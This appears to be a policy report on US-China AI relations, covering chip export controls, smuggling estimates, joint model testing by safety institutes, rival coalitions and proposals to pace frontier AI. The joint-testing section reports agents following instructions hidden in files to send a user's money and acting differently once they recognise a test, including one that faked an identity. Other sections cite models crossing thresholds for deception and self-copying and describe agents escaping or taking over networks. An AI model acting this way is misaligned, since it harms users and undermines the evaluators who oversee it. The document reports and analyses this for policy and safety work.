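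Finished chips are harder to control than the machines used to make them. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to maintain it, while a server with eight AI chips fits in a crate and can be shipped through any country that doesn't check. Keeping finished chips out of China therefore depends on the country with the weakest enforcement, just as blocking dangerous requests depends on the AI supplier with the weakest safeguards.

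Besides persuading allies to restrict exports, Washington can regulate their companies' exports directly. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains the US "foreign direct product" rules, which cover goods made abroad with American software, technology or factory equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment. When the United States extended these rules to more chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. An ally that writes its own controls can therefore keep some say over its companies' exports.

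### From the first controls to the H200

The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. A year later, after seeing Chinese buyers evade the controls through third countries, it extended them to weaker chips and more countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It also added some machines to the controls, apparently to match new Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

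In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, extended them to high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted 140 more organizations, most of them Chinese but a few from Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In January 2025 the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set rules for how chip factories and packaging companies check their customers. The same month, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world but exempted some close allies. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced it.

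Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line, but can still train advanced models. Officials hoped that selling it would slow China's effort to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for such sales and introduced case-by-case review.

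Nvidia may ship at most half as many H200s to China as it ships to customers in the United States. Each chip must pass through the United States for testing, and the government collects a 25% tariff there. The rule in the Federal Register also requires buyers to screen their own customers, so that a banned company can't rent the chips from an approved one. These conditions cover supply, military use and resale, but they don't require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

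Beijing has restricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chips more than Washington has. By May 2026 the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms* reported that none had received any. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that China's government was holding back purchases to keep money flowing to its own chip industry. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* mentions another reported worry, that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

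Several large internet companies did later receive about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping this generation of chips to China and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, so the sales figure must exclude most of the Hong Kong stock.

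### The rule of 16 November

Chinese companies that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could usually rent them in countries such as Malaysia until 16 November, when the Commerce Department restricted this. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

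The limit of twelve million units equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold some regulators use for a frontier model. The limit is therefore low enough to stop frontier training on rented chips abroad, provided that data centres report their customers honestly. The limit counts linked data centres together but not separate ones, so a company might still rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres, which would help it serve customers and run experiments but not train one very large model.

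The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. Data centres that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes two large exceptions, which still let Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States, and rent them abroad for systems that only recommend content or products.

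Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that allied data centres can still get American chips. But they have to know much more about their customers. A German operator, for example, must find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies. If the operator can't or won't provide this information, its supplier has to treat that as a warning sign.

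Other partners face a heavier burden. The rule requires a licence for chips sent to the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved parties. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers of advanced chips will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, because the easier route is open only to companies from Taiwan and certain listed countries. In Malaysia and Singapore, an American cloud company can import chips by filing a monthly report, while a local competitor waits for a licence. This gives local companies a reason to resent the controls their governments are supposed to enforce.

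Washington has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that Nvidia also cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July and told data centre operators that most of their business must come from outside China.

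The rule may not fully survive a legal challenge, because the Commerce Department's power over remote access is in doubt. The June order on Anthropic's models raised the same doubt. The department backed a bill that would settle the question, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether the department could impose every part of the rule without that bill.

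### How much computing power gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted doubtful allegations and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and got about 700,000.

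Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. One is a criminal case against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The other comes from press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but the missing chips may not all have gone to China.

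Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10% to 80%. If 240,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be 300,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.4 million at 10%. Estimates from analysts at ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security overlap with Epoch AI's, but the three are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's work and Epoch AI used parts of it in its count of dealers.

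Even less is known about how much computing power China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a wide range because cloud companies don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, but claims to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rentals abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. If that forecast is roughly right, checks on data centre customers will matter more than searches at ports.

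China's own chips are still well behind American ones. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei's likely output of computing power at 1% to 2% of the American level. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is probably one reason. Feith supports the controls, and outsiders have to infer Huawei's output from limited evidence, but the gap would still be large even if the estimate were far off.

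Beijing has not let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which provide about as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. This suggests it is willing to accept slower AI progress now for the sake of its own chip industry.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Supporters of the controls argue that an American lead allows time for safety. An American company that delays a release by six weeks may lose first place if its Chinese rival is a month behind, but would still be ahead if the rival is a year behind. Reuters reported in November that Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A lead could also give Washington leverage, because Beijing would have something to gain from a deal.

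But an American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer, and a lead over China gives neither more time against the other. The lead also depends on more than chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but warned that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and local opposition were making it harder to build more.

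Export controls can at least partly deny computing power to China's armed forces, but they do little directly against criminals and terrorists. Sixteen H200 chips, about 2% of the rental limit in the November rule, have enough memory to hold Moonshot's Kimi K3. The limit also applies only to companies from the listed countries, so it wouldn't stop a ransomware gang in Europe from renting the same machines.

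The indirect effect is more promising. If a shortage of chips delays the next Chinese open-weight model by three months, criminals everywhere wait three months longer for it, and software companies can use the time to fix flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, so a three-month delay would be substantial.

Critics reply that the controls make Beijing suspicious of everything else Washington says about AI risk. In response to the November rule, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A Chinese official who believes that accusation will probably see a proposal to limit dangerous models as another attempt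 to hold China back, much as Jake Sullivan thought the Chinese delegation did in Geneva.

Yet Chinese work on safety has grown while the controls have been in force. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks. An Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his own company's. The controls may harm negotiations between officials more than they harm research.

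The other criticism is that the controls push China to become self-sufficient, after which Washington would lose its leverage and much of its knowledge of what China is building. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's advanced chip market, and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share had fallen to effectively zero. Investors evidently expected the November rule to help Chinese chipmakers and hurt Chinese AI developers. The day after the rule, shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%, while those of the AI developer Z.ai fell 6.8%.

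The H200 is the best available test of this criticism. Washington eased controls on the chip partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but Beijing told those companies to hold back on buying it. Loosening the controls now would therefore probably not stop China's drive for self-sufficiency. It is harder to say what would have happened without the 2022 controls. China already wanted its own chip industry, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

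### Chips for safety

Some people have suggested that the United States ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, an idea known as "chips for safety". For example, Washington might license more chips if China let outsiders test its strongest models before release. Its appeal is that each side would get something it wants. It would also give American negotiators an answer when Chinese officials ask, as they did in Geneva, why they should discuss safety while the controls remain.

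The United States rejected such a trade in 2024. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks it should do so again in 2026 and that a grand bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Several good reasons support his view.

Under a deal that traded chips for safety commitments, China could abandon its side in a day, but the chips would be hard to take back. If the United States shipped 100,000 a month and discovered after nine months that China had broken its promise, 900,000 would already be in Chinese data centres. More computing power would also help Chinese developers build stronger models, including open-weight ones, so the safety commitments would have to reduce the risk by more than the chips increased it.

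Offering China chips in exchange for safety measures might also discourage measures it would take anyway. Beijing has its own reasons to keep terrorists from making a virus, but if it expected chips in return, it might wait for a better offer.

Renting out chips would solve the first of these problems, because Washington could license a fixed amount of computing power in a third country and cancel the licence after a breach. But Beijing is trying to avoid that sort of dependence, so it would probably value rented chips much less than chips it owned.

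The United States may also have less to offer than it seems. Beijing has kept most of the H200s out, so it would presumably want Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines, which Washington is least willing to sell. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump, without mentioning safety, has already told Fox News he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, so China has little reason to make concessions for something it may get by waiting. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which an analyst told CNA leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promises. Congress could also write the limits on remote access into law.

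The case for compensating China is stronger when a commitment would require a real sacrifice from it. For example, a rule against publishing the weights of very dangerous models would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. Even then, instead of offering chips, Washington could offer to place an equal limit on its own developers, which is closer to the exchange of modest constraints that Chris McGuire has proposed.

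Singer would limit the talks to extreme risks and start with how each country tests its models. MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire also want export controls left out of the talks. But McGuire thinks the United States should tighten the controls while the talks go on, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). From Beijing's point of view, this would mean cooperating on safety while losing access to chips, without being able to object to the controls in the talks.

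### When trade officials run the AI talks

Fudan University's researchers predicted in May that the dialogue would lean towards export controls because trade negotiators were coordinating it. The overlap between the AI talks and export controls has since grown. Bessent chaired the September exchange on AI, and the Commerce Department said that his Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November chip rule. He would therefore struggle to tell Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's side of both the trade and AI talks, that another department is responsible for chips.

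Chips were already part of a bargain between the United States and China before the two countries discussed AI safety. Under an informal understanding that has supported their trade truce, Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals to American factories. China could therefore respond to the November rule by cutting mineral supplies or cooperating less in the AI talks.

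So far Beijing has reacted cautiously in public. After the rule came out, Xi said the two countries should manage disagreements they can't resolve immediately, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting didn't mention chips. VOA reported in late November that China had extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports. If the AI exchange promised for November didn't take place, the chip dispute is another possible reason.

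The two governments could reduce the overlap without changing who is in charge. Technical specialists could meet on a separate fixed date, with an agenda that excludes chips, and trade officials could handle complaints about the controls in other meetings. Bessent and He could still cancel the specialists' meetings. The incident channel most needs protection from the dispute, because an AI agent could escape into a Chinese network while trade talks were broken off. Neither government has said whether the channel would stay open.

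## Joint testing among allies, and the rival coalitions

An agreement on dangerous AI models needs people who can measure how dangerous a model is. Several US allies have set up government institutes to do this, and the institutes have tested models together since 2024. China doesn't belong to their network, and in July 2026 it founded an international AI organization of its own.

### What the institutes do

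AI safety and security institutes study what new models can do, especially whether they could help someone hack a company or build a weapon. Their researchers design tests, run them on models (sometimes before release, if the developer agrees) and publish much of what they learn. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is one example. Most institutes can't order a company to change or withhold a model, but the European Union's AI Office has more power because it also enforces the EU's AI law.

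In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

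The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members settled this in San Diego in December 2025. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The narrower focus on measurement probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. CAISI, the American institute, wrote in February 2026 that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

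Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. It advises outside evaluators on choosing a test, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and recording what happened.

### What the joint tests found

The network's first joint test used very easy material, including school mathematics problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On the mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one. The three teams compared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software read the model's answers and how long it let the model reason. After the correction, the score in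 Singapore's run rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, mainly because the teams had instructed the model differently. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions. Both scores were valid, but the British score was closer to what a casual user would get and the American score to what a determined user could get, which matters more when testing for dangerous abilities.

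The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards worked in ten languages. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on languages including Cantonese and Kiswahili.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The institutes tested two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, on fraud and leaks of private information. Each model faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

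The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best results were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the drop is so large that agents were probably harder to make safe. But an agent could also fail without doing harm, by refusing an innocent request or being unable to work its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out.

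Some agents noticed that the test was a simulation. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while remarking that such simulations should be used responsibly. If an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, any laboratory's results could be misleading.

The institutes also used two other models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than the humans, so a government that relied on automatic scoring would tend to overrate a model's safety.

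A separate part of the exercise covered hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office ran these tests with Britain and Australia, using 119 hacking puzzles and varying the agents' instructions, tools and settings. Most of these changes made little difference to the scores, and the choice of puzzle set made the most. In one puzzle, a wrong file name in the instructions also caused four of ten attempts to fail by itself.

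### The same test in Singapore and Korea

Singapore and South Korea then ran a test in parallel, which shows how far two friendly laboratories can differ. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the results. The two institutes agreed on 11 office scenarios, such as handling a refund or setting up accounts for a new employee. The agents had to do the job without leaking private data, with no attacker involved. Each institute ran each scenario ten times with each of three unnamed models, for 660 runs in all.

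| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Safe and correct, Singapore | Safe and correct, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores differed widely. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and in the software that connected each model to its tools. Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic judge on safety about 18% of the time at each institute, so the judge is a less likely cause.

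If a rule had required agents to be fully safe in at least half their runs before release, model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. The United States and China would have the same problem with much less goodwill, and each could accuse the other of adjusting its test set-up to get the result it wanted.

The Korean results for model C show another way safety tests can mislead. The model was so poor at the work that 82% of the safety conditions could not be checked. For example, nobody can check whether an email leaked a password if the agent never sent the email. A weak model can therefore look safe, and the next version may be more dangerous simply because it can complete the tasks.

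### Who runs the models

Taking part in a joint test doesn't necessarily enable a country to repeat it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published record of what each member did in the three network exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is also no record of Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the three.

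Adan and colleagues note that the documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. They also found that the United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the exercise used hacking-test software that the American institute had written. They found no later exercise by the whole network. The other members can evidently work without the United States, but the joint testing has depended on a few institutes, chiefly those of Singapore and Britain.

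In any US-China test, neither government would accept a result it couldn't reproduce, so each would have to run the models itself. Kenya and Canada, by contrast, could rely on colleagues they trusted.

### Why China is outside

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with the United States, the EU and 26 other countries. The declaration recognized that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm and supported an "internationally inclusive" network of research on its safety. A year later the AI safety institutes launched their network without China, an absence MacCarthy and Schonander call unfortunate.

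The declaration didn't oblige anyone to share tests, and the network had a different origin. It grew out of a statement that the United States signed in Seoul in May 2024 with the EU and nine other governments, all of them American allies or close partners. China had no national institute at the time. In February 2025 several Chinese universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country abroad. The lack of an institute can't fully explain China's absence from the network, and political distrust is the likelier reason, because the network also admits other government offices and its membership hasn't changed since the association appeared.

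### Chinese tests for extreme risks

Several bodies handle testing in China. The internet regulator requires developers to assess their public chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Many of the forbidden questions concern politics, so a high score does little to show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

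Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has studied the more extreme risks. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models from China and abroad in seven areas, each with a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which the risk is unacceptable. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for carrying out AI research beyond human control. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or for copying themselves. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.

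These results date from July 2025 and are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. But they show that Chinese scientists were already testing for most of the dangers that worry Western institutes, including loss of control, which Chinese officials had treated as theoretical in Geneva a year earlier.

### What the two countries could compare

The hard part is comparing tests without sharing anything dangerous. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organize a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive information or the specialist biological knowledge that goes into some models. Canada's institute takes a similar position in an essay for the network. It favours as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold hazardous datasets and techniques that have bypassed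 safeguards.

| What they might share | Risk in sharing it |
|---|---|
| Methods, such as the number of attempts and the scoring rules | Low, since institutes already publish many of them |
| Thresholds, or the score at which a government would act | Low, though a developer could aim just below the line |
| Results for a released model | Moderate, because a high score shows criminals which model to use |
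| Hazardous questions, correct answers and successful tricks | High, because they could help an attacker directly |

If each side keeps its questions secret, neither can be sure that the other's test is as hard as its own. To check, each side could run its own test on the same older open-weight models, for example five of clearly different ability, and exchange only the scores. Two unrelated tests would have a 1 in 120 chance of ranking the five models in the same order, so a matching order would be good evidence that the tests measured something similar. The thresholds would need more work, since Singapore and Korea agreed on the order but not on the scores.

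The two governments could start with harmless questions, as the network did. In its pilot, which used school mathematics, the three institutes found a software error by sharing all their code and logs. It is better to discover such an error at this stage than during a dispute over a biological weapons test, and the two governments could share all their code and logs for the same purpose.

The two countries would be less equal in checking new models. American testers can download and test Chinese open-weight models, as CAISI already does, but Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models, and Anthropic doesn't sell to China. Beijing would have to rely on American reports or on a third country that both sides trusted. Singapore might be able to do this because it has led much of the network's testing and has good relations with both governments. But an American company would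 still have to let Singapore test its model, and Beijing would have to believe the result.

### Three coalitions

While the institutes compare tests, governments have been forming larger groups around AI.

The US State Department launched **Pax Silica** in December 2025 to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The declaration is a political promise to cooperate rather than a treaty, so each government must act through its own laws, including its export controls.

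**The G7 proposal** is less developed. At the June 2026 summit, governments floated a US-led coalition that would shape the rules for AI. Writing a month later, MacCarthy and Schonander were unsure whether it would go ahead and wanted it kept separate from the US-China talks. Such a coalition could give allies a say in American policy, or the United States could use it mainly to seek their endorsement.

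**The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** is the most formal of the three. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founders signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. *بقيادة صينية* (2026), from the Arabic news site Arab48, counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua mentions no power to test models, inspect companies or punish members.

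| | Pax Silica | G7 proposal | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | United States | United States | China |
| Members | US allies and partners in Asia, Europe and the Gulf | None yet as of July 2026 | 29 founders, many from Africa and Asia |
| Main purpose | Secure supply chains | Shape AI rules | Cooperation and governance |
| Legal form | Political declaration | An idea | Intergovernmental agreement |

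China first proposed WAICO in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Pax Silica began five months later, so the Center for American Progress's description of WAICO as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica doesn't quite fit the order of events. The two also differ in purpose, since Pax Silica organizes the supply of hardware and WAICO offers its members a voice in governance.

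None of the three was set up to keep dangerous models from criminals. WAICO might still become useful for that if its members run many Chinese open-weight models. A safe-use guide from Shanghai could reach ministries that would ignore one from Washington. But WAICO would need technical staff, and it might find it hard to criticize a Chinese model because China hosts it.

### Rules made by two

Many governments have reason to fear that Washington and Beijing will settle the rules between themselves. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His remark applies to a US-China deal as much as to an American one. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026), thinks Washington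 is using the talks to push global rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage. He believes China only wants a fairer say, but a country outside both camps might suspect Beijing of the same aim as Washington.

Singer takes the opposite view. He thinks the United States and China must lay the foundation first, although he accepts that some protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be global. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that regular contact between the two countries' specialists could gradually expand to include other governments. They have in mind informal networks like those that financial and other regulators already use to work together, and the wider group would have no power to regulate.

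The 2015 US-China hacking accord supports both sides of this argument. The G20 and several allies could copy it quickly because the two countries had already drafted it, but that also left them little chance to improve its weak test of intent.

If American and Chinese specialists only exchange testing methods, other countries lose little and may learn something once the methods are published. But a limit on publishing model weights could affect a French or Korean developer that had no part in choosing the threshold, especially if Washington and Beijing then pressed other governments to adopt it. Allied governments should therefore have a say before the two powers agree on such a limit.

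US allies also have more specific interests in the talks. They need warnings about stray AI agents, which the incident channel doesn't promise them, and reliable access to American models for their own defence. Allies that make chips or chipmaking machines would want to know early if Washington planned to trade away controls that had cost their companies sales.

US allies have different interests. An ally that hosts American bases may want a quick understanding with Beijing on military AI, while one with a large chip industry may fear a hasty bargain. The Center for American Progress recommends that Washington coordinate with its allies before it seriously considers any joint testing with China. Coordination would protect allies from surprises, but requiring every ally to agree could delay even a harmless exchange.

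Consulting through the institutes' network would be faster. American officials could use its guide to good practice as a starting text for the talks, since CAISI helped shape it and nine other members have agreed to it. They could then tell the network what China accepted or wanted to change. Beijing could do the same with WAICO's members. The guide contains no hazardous questions, so the two governments could discuss it in full and let other countries see the result.

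## Verified limits on the pace of frontier development

Testing, screening and warnings would leave American and Chinese companies free to build stronger models as fast as they can. A more demanding proposal is for both countries to slow down together so that safety work has time to catch up, with each able to check that the other is doing so. Supporters call this pacing. Neither government has agreed to it.

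### What the proposals ask for

The word "pacing" caught on in late July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. More than 1,300 employees eventually signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress.

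The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter article that reprints the text, stresses that this means preparing to coordinate later, not slowing down now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps in deference to the politics in Washington.

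Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over the entire internet. By pacing, he means that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders would confirm that they had, without a halt to training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

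His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

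The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorized distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed speed limits in American law to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

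The Center for American Progress concentrated on diplomacy. It wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack in September, let them ask questions, and then ask directly whether China was open to pacing. It hoped this would lead to an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a pledge to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The governments agreed on an emergency line, the incident channel, but their public statements don't mention pacing.

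None of these documents defines exactly what would slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are more specific, proposing thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power from its riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that limiting the pace of development would do more good than harm, so they mostly recommend preparations that would be cheap or useful even if AI never automated its own development.

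### Whether China would slow down

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was predicting what China would do, and Washington is not known to have asked Beijing whether it would pause. The Center for American Progress points out that his remark can be read hopefully, since Chinese cooperation would remove the stated reason for refusing, or as a sign that Washington wouldn't slow down in any case.

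Trump's objection is broader. He called fears about AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", The New Indian Express reports. The American public seems more cautious. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll by the Associated Press and NORC that found 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

Beijing has neither offered to slow down nor publicly ruled it out. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for human control of AI. Many observers took a post by China's state broadcaster as a list of conditions for the September talks. The post demanded that Washington first investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028.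 That assessment seems generous, since one state's future audit requirement falls far short of a national system that Chinese officials could rely on.

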